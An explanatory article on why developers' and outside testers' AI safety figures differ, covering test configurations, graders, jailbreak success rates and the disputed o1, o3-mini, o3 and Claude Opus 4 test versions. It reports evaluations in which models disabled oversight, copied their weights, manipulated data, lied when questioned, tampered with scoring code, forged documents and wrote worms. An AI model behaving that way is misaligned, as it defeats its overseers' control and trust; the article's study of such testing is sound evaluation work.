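# Model configurations in AI safety testing: why developers' and outside testers' numbers differ

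## What a safety number measures and what a configuration contains

AI safety testing measures how often a large language model produces harmful output or takes harmful actions under set conditions. These models generate text in reply to requests and increasingly operate software. Developers, the companies that train the models, run safety tests before release and publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model. Outside testers (government institutes, academics, campaign groups, security firms, journalists) run their own tests, usually through the public app or the API, the programming interface that lets app builders send requests to a model from their own software. Both groups report results under the model's name, and their figures often disagree.

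Some of that disagreement comes from what each group tested. People seldom use a model on its own, because the developer adds instructions, filters, settings and tools. A configuration is everything in this arrangement that stays fixed during a test, including the checkpoint, a version of the model's weights saved at one point in training. Changing the configuration can change the safety figure, even when the product name stays the same.

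### How a safety metric is made

To calculate a safety metric, a tester collects a set of prompts, has the model answer them, passes the answers to a grader and reports the share that the grader puts in one category. The grader may be a person, a list of forbidden phrases or, now most often, another AI model.

In the system card for its o1 model, OpenAI (2024) used an automatic grader to compute two such shares. The first, not_unsafe, is the share of answers that contain nothing unsafe under OpenAI's policy. The second, not_overrefuse, is the share of harmless requests that the model complied with, including ones that only look alarming, such as a programmer asking how to "kill" a Python process. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. They need to be read together because a model that refused everything would score 1 on not_unsafe and 0 on not_overrefuse. On requests that combined text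 and images, OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 0.99 on not_unsafe but only 0.48 on not_overrefuse, while the newer o1 scored 0.96 on both.

The result depends heavily on the choice of prompts. GPT-4o's not_unsafe score was 0.99 on OpenAI's standard set, 0.945 on toxic conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and 0.713 on a set OpenAI wrote to be difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a successor metric, the safe completion rate, which covers the model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI computes it on conversations that its earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

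Testers who attack a model usually report an attack success rate. In plain words this is the share of adversarial attempts that obtain the harmful output, and many of the attempts are jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals. What counts as one attempt varies. When OpenAI opened o1 to public attack on a platform run by the testing firm Gray Swan, it counted every submission, and 6% of the text attacks on violence and self-harm succeeded. Academic work more often counts goals, a goal being one harmful thing that the attacker wants. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the usual form, which amounts to:

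attack success rate = goals with at least one success in up to K responses ÷ all goals

K matters because a model's answers vary from one try to the next. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when p is 1%, 90 tries raise that chance to about 60%, although the model is no weaker. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found this effect in a published comparison of two attack methods on the same model. One method had scored 0.89 based on the best of 392 responses per goal, while the other had scored 0.31 based on a single response per goal.

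Results vary as much with the grader as with the counting rule. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three openly available models, one of which translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A grader that checked only for refusal phrases gave this translation attack a 96.0% success rate, while a grader model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was gave it 2.7%. The researchers read the 50 answers selected for one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

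Testers who grade by the same written criteria can still set different thresholds for a successful attack. That second grader's scheme, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal 0 and converts two ratings out of 5, for specificity and convincingness, into a score between 0 and 1. Nguyen and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a success. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a Canadian test of four chatbots, requires at least 0.75, with both ratings at 4 or more. An answer rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625, so only Nguyen and colleagues would count it as a success. Under its stricter threshold, the Canadian test counted 145 successes in 420 attack conversations, or 35%.

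Grader mistakes can also separate two models that are equally safe. Write α for the true rate of harmful answers. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate is, on average:

(share of harmful answers the grader catches) × α + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and a grader is right 80% of the time on each. If the grader's mistakes are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly misses on the other, the measured rate is 60% for the first and 46% for the second.

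### From the keyboard to the answer

When someone asks a chatbot app which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, several things can happen to the message before a reply appears.

Routing decides which model and which checkpoint receives the message. The user may see only a product name. Steel and colleagues tested a model named GPT-5.3-chat through OpenAI's API and found that the ChatGPT app mostly served the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the more powerful GPT-5.5.

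The product then places a system prompt before the user's words, with instructions about tone, permitted subjects or safety. The developer writes this prompt for its own app, and an app builder writes it for a product built on the API. Models do not always follow it. OpenAI trained o1 to put OpenAI's own system messages above an app builder's instructions, and an app builder's instructions above the user's. In OpenAI's tests where a system message and a user message conflicted, o1 followed the system message 78% of the time.

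An input classifier is a separate model that screens each request and can block it before the main model replies. The classifier in Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, was the most active one Steel and colleagues encountered, blocking at least one message in 87% of their test conversations. Many of the blocked messages were harmless opening messages.

If the request passes, the model processes it. The protection at this stage comes from safety training, which has adjusted the model's weights to make it likely to refuse certain requests. The reasoning mode determines whether the model works through the problem before answering, and for how long. Sampling settings also apply, including temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is.

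The model may have tools, such as web search, code execution, or access to the user's email. Tools give the model new text, which can contain hostile instructions planted by a third party. A grader also has to judge the model's actions as well as its words, because a model that declines a request in its reply may already have sent the email it was asked to send.

An output classifier screens the reply on its way to the user. The product can then withhold the reply, cut it off partway, or add a crisis line's phone number.

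Account monitoring works across messages and conversations, often after the reply has been sent, and can lead to a warning or suspension. It can also change how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, so two people who ask the same question can be subject to different policies. OpenAI also runs a monitor that watches for unauthorized actions by Astra itself. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action, but a task that came through the API stops. A tester who sends each request from a fresh account will see little of the effect of account monitoring, while one who sends hundreds of attacks from a single account may see a lot of it.

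Together these protections are a model's safeguards. OpenAI sorts them into the model level (training), the system level (classifiers and monitoring that warn or block) and the usage level (action against accounts). A request through the API generally meets fewer of them than a message typed into the app, but an API can still include safeguards outside the model. Steel and colleagues found a child-safety classifier in Google's API, for example. They reached every API through OpenRouter, a broker that can pass requests to a third party's servers, so the routing may have affected their results.

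### The metric as a function

Chouldechova and colleagues write a system's response to a prompt P as L(P; φ), where φ stands for the system prompt, the temperature and every other setting that governs the system L. If φ is spelled out and the grader added, a safety metric becomes a function:

**r(checkpoint, access route, system prompt, classifiers, reasoning mode; prompts, grader)**

The expression's value is the share that the tester reports, such as the share of harmful answers. The configuration goes before the semicolon and the test after it. Tools and sampling settings are part of the configuration, and the number of attempts is part of the test. The short form omits these three on the assumption that a fair comparison holds them constant.

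A model's name fixes only the first of these arguments, and sometimes not even that. In the Astra card, OpenAI compares the new model with the latest versions of its older ones, and notes that the older models' scores may therefore differ from those it published at their launch. The o1 card similarly cautions that the production model's figures "may vary slightly" with system updates, final parameters, the system prompt and other factors. Outsiders later disputed whether OpenAI had released the same o1 that it tested.

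Developers do state some of the arguments. OpenAI ran its main safe-completion tests on Astra without system-level safeguards, which sets the classifier argument to "none", and says that its jailbreak tests measure only one layer of protection. It ran the tests for users under 18 with that age group's protections on. In its September announcement, OpenAI charted Astra's hacking ability with the wider access it gives cybersecurity defenders, and noted in the caption that this is "not the default production configuration". Developers can also get the settings wrong. On 22 September 2026, less than three weeks after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

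Correct figures for the same model can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A tester sends a model 1,000 harmful requests with no system prompt and no classifier, and the model gives 200 harmful answers, or 20%. With a system prompt that tells the model to take care, the number falls to 120, or 12%. The developer then adds an output classifier that stops 90% of harmful answers. Now 20 harmful answers (2%) get through without the system prompt, and 12 (1.2%) get through with it.

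| Invented figures: share of requests that end in a harmful answer | No system prompt | With system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 20% | 12% |
| With classifier | 2% | 1.2% |

All four figures are true of "the model". An academic who calls the API with an empty system prompt could publish 20% in the same week that the developer publishes 1.2% for its app, and both would be right. Readers could also rank models wrongly. If a rival's bare model gave harmful answers to 10% of the same requests, that would be half this bare model's rate, but readers who compared it with the 2% figure would think the rival was five times worse.

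The example simplifies real systems by assuming that the classifier catches nine in ten harmful answers whether or not the system prompt has already removed the easy cases. In practice, the answers that get past one layer may be the ones most likely to get past the next.

Published pairs of results that differ in only one part of the configuration are less common than they should be, but the Astra card has one. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces and counted unintended outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases and leaked data, with and without a confirmation policy. This policy, which users get by default, tells the model when to ask the user before acting. It cut the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Because the same policy removed more than half of one model's failures and about an eighth of the other's,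 the effect of a configuration layer has to be measured separately for each model.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the system prompt, model size, attacking model and attack budget all materially changed the attack success rate. The paper itself studies the spread of results among variants of a single attack, and it calls a lone success rate "not wrong" but incomplete without that spread.

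How much of the difference between a developer's and an outside tester's published figures for the same model comes from the arguments to the left of the semicolon? Which values of those arguments should a published safety figure describe?

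## The o1 system card and the version OpenAI released

OpenAI released o1 in ChatGPT on 5 December 2024 and published its system card the same day. Over the next two weeks it emerged that some of the card's figures came from a different checkpoint than the one in ChatGPT. Because the dispute was almost entirely about the checkpoint, the case isolates the first argument of the function above.

Two checkpoints can share most of their training and still behave differently. A developer first trains a base model on a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model follows instructions, formats its answers as asked and refuses certain requests, saving checkpoints along the way. OpenAI was still post-training o1 while many of the tests were running.

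### What OpenAI disclosed on 5 December

OpenAI cautioned near the start of the card that production figures "may vary slightly". At the head of the dangerous-capability tests, it repeated the caution without the word "slightly" and added that the model it had tested there as o1 was "a near-final, post-mitigation model", meaning one that had received the safety training needed for launch. OpenAI wrote that METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, had evaluated "an earlier checkpoint". Outside experts who probed o1 for harmful behavior, a practice known as red teaming, had used "various snapshots" (another word for checkpoints) between October and early December.

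A careful reader could therefore have worked out that some tests had not been run on the released model. But OpenAI reported all the results under the name o1, and did not name the checkpoints, list which one each test used, or describe how the near-final model differed from the released one.

The dangerous-capability tests mattered most because their results determined whether OpenAI could release the model. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy (the ability to act and acquire resources without human help), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its ratings after safety training were Medium or lower. It rated o1 Medium for persuasion and CBRN threats, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy.

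### A successor that scored lower

o1 succeeded o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, collected the early reactions to the new card in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (December 2024). On release day, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel had posted that o1 was worse than o1-preview in many ways by OpenAI's own benchmarks. The card bears him out on these tests:

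| Scores as printed on 5 December 2024 (higher means safer in the first four rows, more capable in the last two) | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult refusal set: answers that are not unsafe | 0.934 | 0.92 |
| XSTest: harmless but alarming-looking requests that the model answers | 0.976 | 0.94 |
| Jailbreaks collected from human testers: answers that are not unsafe | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| StrongREJECT: safety against the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques | 0.84 | 0.72 |
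| College-level hacking challenges solved, with 12 attempts at each | 25% | 13% |
| MLE-bench: machine-learning competitions with at least a bronze medal, with 10 attempts | 37% | 24% |

o1 was ahead on other tests. It picked the right answer to 96% of the ambiguous questions in a test for stereotyping, for instance, against 63% for o1-preview. Still, a successor that solved about half as many college-level hacking challenges called for an explanation. Patel suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model too much or cut its thinking time to make it more usable.

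An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon gave a different explanation. He wrote that some of the benchmarks "were not run on the release version of o1". In another thread he added that the dangerous-capability tests had used an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". Asked why OpenAI did not test the current version and revise the card, he answered that progress was so fast that the company had to write more and more of these cards. He also wrote that the tests were mainly meant to certify that models are not dangerous, and only secondarily to show off what they could do.

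Mowshowitz had already drafted a review that took the card at face value, though he had found several of the scores hard to believe. He rewrote it after reading Roon's replies. He mainly objected that OpenAI had released o1 with test results from a substantially worse model, published under o1's name, although the tests were meant to find dangerous capabilities before release. He also objected that OpenAI had given no results for o1 pro, a more powerful version that went on sale at the same time. On the morning of 11 December he sent OpenAI his draft and asked which parts of the card described the released model. By the afternoon of 13 December he had received no substantive reply.

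His conclusion covered almost the whole card, including the refusal and jailbreak scores. The one exception was METR's results, which looked so strong to him that he presumed METR had tested the finished o1. METR corrected him, saying that it too had tested an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI had written in the card.

### Two checkpoints, named two weeks later

On 17 December OpenAI began offering o1 through the API. OpenAI (2024) described this version, o1-2024-12-17, as a new post-trained version of the model it had put into ChatGPT two weeks before, and said that ChatGPT would switch to it soon. An outside tester who used o1 through the API was therefore testing a newer checkpoint than any in the system card.

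Two days later OpenAI added a section on the scope of testing to the online card. The page is still dated 5 December, and only a footnote gives the date of the addition, 19 December. In the new section, OpenAI named two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release, and assigned most of the tests to one or the other. According to a second footnote, the card does not cover the improved o1 of 17 December or any later update.

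| Test | Version, by OpenAI's account of 19 December | Complications |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, jailbreaks, made-up facts, bias | o1-dec5-release | None found in the card |
| Conflicts between system, app-builder and user instructions | Not assigned | Stands under a heading that OpenAI left out of its list |
| Chain-of-thought safety | o1-dec5-release | OpenAI describes these tests as run on o1-preview's output |
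| Multilingual performance | o1-dec5-release | None found in the card |
| External red teaming, including Gray Swan, Apollo Research and METR | o1-near-final-checkpoint | Red teamers used "various snapshots"; Apollo's transcripts name the model o1-redteam |
| Preparedness (dangerous capability) tests | o1-near-final-checkpoint | Some tests used a version without the safety training |
| US and UK AI safety institutes | Not assigned | OpenAI mentions only "a version of the o1 model" and leaves the results out |
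| Anything on o1-2024-12-17 | None | OpenAI excludes this version |

The card is inconsistent about which model OpenAI used in its chain-of-thought tests. A chain of thought is the text that a reasoning model such as o1 writes while it works on a problem. OpenAI had a second model check about 100,000 of these texts for signs of deception, and it flagged 0.17% of them. OpenAI attributes that rate to "o1's responses" in the card, but explains in the preceding paragraph that o1-preview produced the texts. The new section did not remove this contradiction. OpenAI also used o1-preview for a check on the summaries of these texts that ChatGPT shows to users. Since OpenAI's word is the only evidence of which model was used in each test, this slip is a reason to trust the other assignments slightly less.

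By OpenAI's account, two similar results in the card also came from different versions of o1. On jailbreaks from human testers, o1-dec5-release scored 0.94, so about 6% of its answers were unsafe. In Gray Swan's public contest, text attacks on o1-near-final-checkpoint also succeeded 6% of the time. The second figure does not confirm the first, because the tests used different attacks and graders as well as different versions of the model.

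### Which o1 the outside testers had

Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, which it defines as covertly pursuing goals that their developers or users do not share. It placed o1 in simulated jobs and told it to pursue a certain goal at all costs, then let it come across evidence that its developers or users wanted something else. OpenAI reports in the card that the model tried to switch off what looked like an oversight mechanism in 5% of cases, tried to copy its own weights elsewhere in 2%, and secretly altered data to serve its goal in 19%. When Apollo later asked about these actions, the model denied them or gave false explanations 99% of the time. Without the instruction to pursue the goal at all costs, the rate of data manipulation fell to 6%.

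In the transcripts that OpenAI printed from Apollo's tests, the model is called o1-redteam, a name that does not appear in the 19 December section. It may be another label for o1-near-final-checkpoint, but OpenAI did not say so. It is also unclear whether the later training would have raised or lowered Apollo's rates. A model that follows instructions better might pursue the goal in its prompt more persistently, or it might defer more readily to its developers' wishes. Apollo's percentages are best quoted as figures for o1-redteam.

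METR ran its version of o1 on a suite of multi-step tasks, using scaffolding, the software that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results. With simple scaffolding, o1 appeared to do worse than a model already on the market. METR then made small changes to the scaffolding, such as having the system choose among six options at each step, and o1 reached the level of people who had two hours for each task. Even then, METR judged that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including cases where the model used its tools incorrectly. METR could not easily fix the tool errors because it did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training.

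The US and UK AI Safety Institutes ran into similar faults. Their joint results are in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published on 18 December 2024. The version they received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so they adjusted their prompts and added simple mechanisms to help it recover from errors. The results were mixed:

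- On 40 public hacking challenges, the US institute's o1 solved 45%, against 35% for the best of the comparison models (o1-preview, GPT-4o and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet).
- On the UK institute's own selection of 47 challenges, o1 solved 36% of those at apprentice level, against 46% for the best comparison model.
- On the UK institute's software engineering tasks, o1 succeeded 50% of the time, against 67% for the best comparison model.
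- On its general reasoning tasks, the gap was only one point, 57% against 58%.

The pattern is consistent with clumsy tool use holding the model back more than weak reasoning did, although small differences could be chance and the task sets differ. The institutes warned that a version "better optimized for tool use" might do better on many of the tests. They made no claims about any other version of o1. The day before they published, OpenAI had put a different checkpoint into the API that supported function calling, which lets a model operate external software.

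### The refusal scores came from the released model

OpenAI later said that the refusal and jailbreak scores came from o1-dec5-release, the version in ChatGPT. By that account, Mowshowitz was wrong about these scores, and the released model did score slightly below its predecessor, o1-preview, on those tests. On the difficult refusal set, o1 scored 0.92 and o1-preview 0.934, but the change differed by category. From o1-preview to o1, the share of answers that were not unsafe fell from 0.961 to 0.866 on requests about non-violent crime and rose from 0.900 to 0.928 on harassment.

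The gap on XSTest is also small in absolute terms. Each of its ten category scores is a multiple of 0.04, which fits 25 prompts per category and 250 in all. If so, o1-preview answered 244 requests and o1 answered 234. That ten-prompt difference could shrink or grow with another set of prompts.

Mowshowitz was most worried by o1's score on StrongREJECT, a public set of jailbreak tests. OpenAI reported goodness@0.1, which measures how safe the model remains against the 10% of jailbreak techniques that work best on each prompt. The card of 5 December gave o1-preview 0.84 and o1 0.72. Mowshowitz called this "substantial backsliding" and hoped the real o1 had reversed it. In the updated online card, OpenAI gives o1-preview 0.66 and leaves o1 at 0.72, which reverses the ranking and makes o1 the safer model on this test. OpenAI does not point out or explain the change in the updated card.

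Few other numbers changed between the two versions of the card. In one self-harm category of the standard refusal test, the scores of o1 with and without safety training swapped, from 1.00 and 0.99 to 0.99 and 1.00. The remaining refusal and jailbreak scores match, as do the scores on made-up facts, Apollo's scheming rates, and the hacking and MLE-bench figures in the text. OpenAI also rewrote its list of safety measures to include deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. On 19 December, OpenAI relabeled the dangerous-capability results but did not replace them with results from the released model.

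Mowshowitz's mistake is easy to make. He knew that o1 was generally better than o1-preview, and Roon had said that some tests used an older checkpoint, so any low score in the card looked like further evidence of that checkpoint. But a released model can be better than its predecessor overall and worse on particular tests, and the surprising StrongREJECT result depended on o1-preview's score.

### Why the older checkpoint matters more for capability tests

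OpenAI's later account supports Mowshowitz on the dangerous-capability tests. Those tests ran on o1-near-final-checkpoint, which Roon described as worse at following instructions than the released model. An out-of-date checkpoint is a more serious flaw here than in a refusal test because a capability test has to establish how much the model can do.

OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests were meant to show that o1 could not do certain harmful things well enough to reach a risk threshold. A stronger checkpoint can presumably do any task that a weaker one can, but it may also succeed where the weaker one fails, so the weaker one's failures do not show that the stronger one would fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that a policy forbids the release of any model that solves more than 20% of a set of professional hacking challenges. The old checkpoint solves 13% and passes. If the released model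 would have solved 22%, the developer has approved a model that its own policy forbids, and the low score gives nobody a reason to check again.

Refusal rates measured on an outdated checkpoint may be too high or too low, because later training can make a model refuse harmful requests more or less often. Anyone with access to the released model can check by sending it similar requests. The dangerous-capability tests are much harder for outsiders to repeat, because OpenAI ran some of them with private questions and some on an unreleased version of o1 without the safety training.

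A model that refuses to answer a question about weapons may still know the answer, so testing a version without safety training removes one source of false reassurance. This testing does not help much if the model fails because it follows instructions poorly. On MLE-bench, where refusals should matter little, the version of o1 without safety training still scored 10 points below o1-preview, and the version with it scored 13 points below.

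Even with the right checkpoint, OpenAI regarded its results as a lower bound. It wrote in the original card that better prompts, further training or longer attempts could bring out abilities that its tests had missed. An older checkpoint lowers that bound further, by an unknown amount. Roon's defense was that the tests exist to certify that a model is not dangerous, but that purpose makes the choice of checkpoint more important, because testing an outdated one could miss a dangerous ability. If the tests were meant to show off the model, an outdated checkpoint would only have undersold it.

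None of this means that o1 was dangerous. Mowshowitz thought o1 might have deserved a Medium rating in more areas, but wrote that he would be surprised if it deserved a High. He worried that the same mistakes could one day lead OpenAI to rate a High model as Medium and release it.

### OpenAI's case for carrying the results over

OpenAI defended its use of the older results in the section added on 19 December. It wrote that the changes after o1-near-final-checkpoint were "incremental post-training improvements" in format following and instruction following, and that the base model had stayed the same. OpenAI had therefore "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable".

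This argument has some merit. Much of a model's knowledge of biology and chemistry comes from its pre-training text, and a little more training in following instructions is unlikely to teach it how to make a pathogen. Many of the tests on biological, chemical and nuclear threats use questions and expert conversations, where formatting errors matter less than in tasks that require the model to operate a computer. On hacking, OpenAI could also cite o1-preview, which had solved more challenges at every level and still received a Low rating. If better instruction following had only raised o1's results to match o1-preview's, the rating would not have changed.

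The weak point in the argument is the word "incremental". OpenAI had said that o1 solved fewer hacking challenges than o1-preview largely because o1-preview followed instructions better, and it improved instruction following between the two checkpoints. METR and the two institutes had run into similar faults, with tool use and output formatting, in the versions they received. A small change in how well a model follows a required format can make a large difference when one malformed command ends a long task.

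The 17 December announcement allows a rough check because it includes SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that was also part of the autonomy tests. In the system card, o1 solved 40.9% of them after safety training. In the announcement, o1-2024-12-17 scored 48.9%, which would be about 40 more problems. o1-preview scored 41.3% in both documents. If OpenAI had switched to an easier way of running the test and rerun o1-preview, that score would probably have changed too.

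The comparison is limited because the newer checkpoint had gone through two further rounds of changes, OpenAI did not describe how it ran the test for the announcement, and it may have copied the old figure for o1-preview. Even so, eight points is a large gain from an update that OpenAI described as "maintaining" the model's capabilities. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the score fell from 47% for o1-dec5-release to 42.6% for o1-2024-12-17. If the two tests were run the same way, post-training on an unchanged base model raised some scores and lowered others by several points within weeks.

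OpenAI did not publish scores for the two checkpoints on the same test or explain how it had determined that the old results still applied. It also left the numerical thresholds for its risk ratings out of the card, so a reader cannot tell whether a gain of eight points would have mattered. OpenAI wrote that it had tested throughout development, "including a final sweep before model launch". Either that sweep included the released checkpoint and OpenAI left out the results, or it did not include the model that the public received.

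OpenAI had already retested a released model, o1-preview. The o1-preview card, like the o1 card, had relied on a near-final checkpoint. For the persuasion tests in the o1 card, OpenAI replaced those results with results from the o1-preview checkpoint it had deployed. The persuasion charts of 5 December therefore compared the finished version of o1-preview with an unfinished version of o1.

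## Model versions tested and released since o1

OpenAI released o3-mini, a faster reasoning model, on 31 January 2025 and named its checkpoints in the system card that day. Six weeks earlier, it had named o1's checkpoints in a late addition to that model's card. The o3-mini card lists two checkpoints, o3-mini-near-final-checkpoint and the launched o3-mini (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI wrote that red teaming and two persuasion tests had used the near-final checkpoint and that "all other evaluations are on the final model". By this account, the hacking, weapons and autonomy tests ran on the version that the public received, whereas o1's had run on the older checkpoint.

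### Gaps in the o3-mini list

OpenAI defended the carried-over red teaming results as it had for o1, citing an unchanged base model and "small incremental post training improvements", though the argument mattered less this time. In a public contest that began on Gray Swan's platform on 4 January, attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time against o3-mini, 1.9% against o1 and 4.0% against GPT-4o. Readers can see that the 3.6% is for the near-final checkpoint.

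However, the list is incomplete. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems from the o1 tests, the launched o3-mini solved 39% using the same scaffolding as the other models. OpenAI also reports 61% with its own scaffolding and tools, but notes that this run used "a non-final checkpoint that differs slightly" from the launch candidate. o3-mini was the first model that OpenAI rated Medium for autonomy, and OpenAI credited the rating to SWE-bench. The 39% score can hardly have been the reason, since o1 scored 48% in the same comparison and OpenAI had rated it Low. The rating therefore seems to rest on the 61% score, which came from a checkpoint that OpenAI did not release. If so, the mistake was on the cautious side, whereas testing an outdated o1 checkpoint could have made o1 look too weak. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the 22-point gap came from the checkpoint, because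 the scaffolding changed as well.

The card also appears to contain results from two versions of o1. Its 48% for o1 on SWE-bench is close to the 48.9% that OpenAI had announced for the API checkpoint of 17 December, and well above the 40.9% in o1's own card. OpenAI wrote that its comparison scores for live models came from their latest versions, so the new figure supports the suspicion that o1's last weeks of training raised its software score by seven or eight points, though OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 problems and may have changed other details. For the hacking challenges, OpenAI copied o1's scores from the earlier card, which used o1-near-final-checkpoint. o3-mini's 21% on college-level challenges is therefore compared with the score of a version of o1 that OpenAI never released.

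OpenAI tested whether o3-mini could reproduce code changes that OpenAI's own engineers had made, and the model scored 0%. OpenAI suspected poor instruction following, because the model often tried to call a command-line tool that it did not have. METR and the two government institutes had found similar faults in unfinished versions of o1. Because these faults also appeared in o3-mini, a launched model, clumsy tool use is weak evidence that a tester was given an outdated checkpoint.

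### "Nearly identical" checkpoints

Testing checkpoints became publicly controversial in April 2025. On 11 April, Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarized a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 and only days with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. A former technical employee called testing checkpoints bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester criticizing the shorter schedule: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

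Addressing one of these two complaints can worsen the other. If a developer keeps training until launch day, testers have no time to test the final version. Giving them an earlier checkpoint allows more time, but the results may be less accurate for the released model. How much this matters depends on how far below the policy's limit the checkpoint scored. A late gain of eight points would not change the conclusion if the checkpoint scored far below the limit, but it could put the released model over the limit if the checkpoint scored just under it.

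In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, published on 16 April, OpenAI (2025) summarized METR's view that tests on a fully trained model give outsiders only limited assurance, and that testing during development may also be needed. On this view, testing intermediate checkpoints is useful but is a poor replacement for testing the released model.

A developer could check whether two checkpoints are "nearly identical" by running both through the same test and publishing both scores. OpenAI published no such pair for o1. For o3-mini, the only candidate was the SWE-bench comparison, in which the scaffolding also changed.

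The o3 card was less precise about versions than the o3-mini card. For work on image-related risks, OpenAI gave red teamers several near-final checkpoints of each model, then grouped the results. OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. The UK institute also received "an early version of the safeguards", so it tested outdated safeguards and possibly an outdated model.

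METR spent 15 days testing models that OpenAI identifies as earlier checkpoints. It estimated that o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about an hour and a half. It also caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of attempts. On one task, which asked the model to speed up a computation, o3 tampered with the scoring code in 5 of 24 runs. These rates are for checkpoints that the public never had. Apollo Research found that o3 and o4-mini scored lower than o1 on its scheming tests, but OpenAI does not say which versions of the three models were compared.

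### The o3 of December and the o3 of April

o3 offers a parallel from capability testing. In December 2024 OpenAI announced the model with a record score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that people find easy and AI systems find hard. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the puzzles, had verified the results: 76% under its limit on computing costs, and 88% with about 172 times as much computing. For the next four months those were the public figures for o3, although the public could not use the model.

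When OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, ARC Prize added a notice to its December post, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI had confirmed that the released version was not the one ARC Prize had tested. Six days later ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) set out the differences and gave the new scores:

| Version of o3 | Setting | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private set |
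|---|---|---|
| o3-preview (December 2024) | Within ARC Prize's cost limit | 76% |
| o3-preview (December 2024) | About 172 times the computing | 88% |
| Released o3 (April 2025) | Low reasoning | 41% |
| Released o3 (April 2025) | Medium reasoning | 53% |

ARC Prize left the high reasoning setting off its leaderboard because the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but it tended to finish the easier puzzles first. At the medium setting, ARC Prize counted seven missing answers as wrong.

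The checkpoint alone cannot explain the fall from 76% to 53%, because several things that can affect the score changed at once under a single name. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the production model has less computing time than o3-preview had. It also said that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but had not trained the released model directly on the puzzles and had tuned it for chat and products.

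The tested o3 was stronger on these puzzles than the released o3, the opposite of what was feared with o1. The December scores therefore overstated the released model's performance. If a safety decision had relied on them, it would have erred toward caution.

### A warning about a version that did not ship

An outside tester's alarming result can also concern a version that is never released to the public. The best-documented case is Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research to look for scheming in an early snapshot of the model, and it published Apollo's summary in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

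Apollo found that the early snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some runs the model tried to write self-propagating worms, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future instances of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, the model sometimes persisted in its deception. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and it did not believe the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Even so, it advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot internally or externally.

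The findings largely matched Anthropic's own observations of the early snapshot, and Anthropic did not dispute them. It attributed most of them to the snapshot obeying harmful instructions in system prompts. Most of Apollo's scenarios included a system prompt that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful, harmless assistant. Anthropic had seen the same behavior in its own tests. When a system prompt cast the early model as a shopping assistant for the dark web, the model placed orders for fentanyl and stolen identities and searched for weapons-grade nuclear material.

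While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the data, judged that the omission was not the sole cause, and made several other changes to the training. Two comparisons in the card show the effect:

- Anthropic gave the model system prompts for apps that deceive their users, such as a medical advice app that sells sham products. Early snapshots complied in almost every case. The final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.
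- In a prefill attack, an API user writes the opening words of the model's own reply so that the model continues them. An early snapshot was seriously vulnerable. After further training, the model was only slightly worse than its predecessors.

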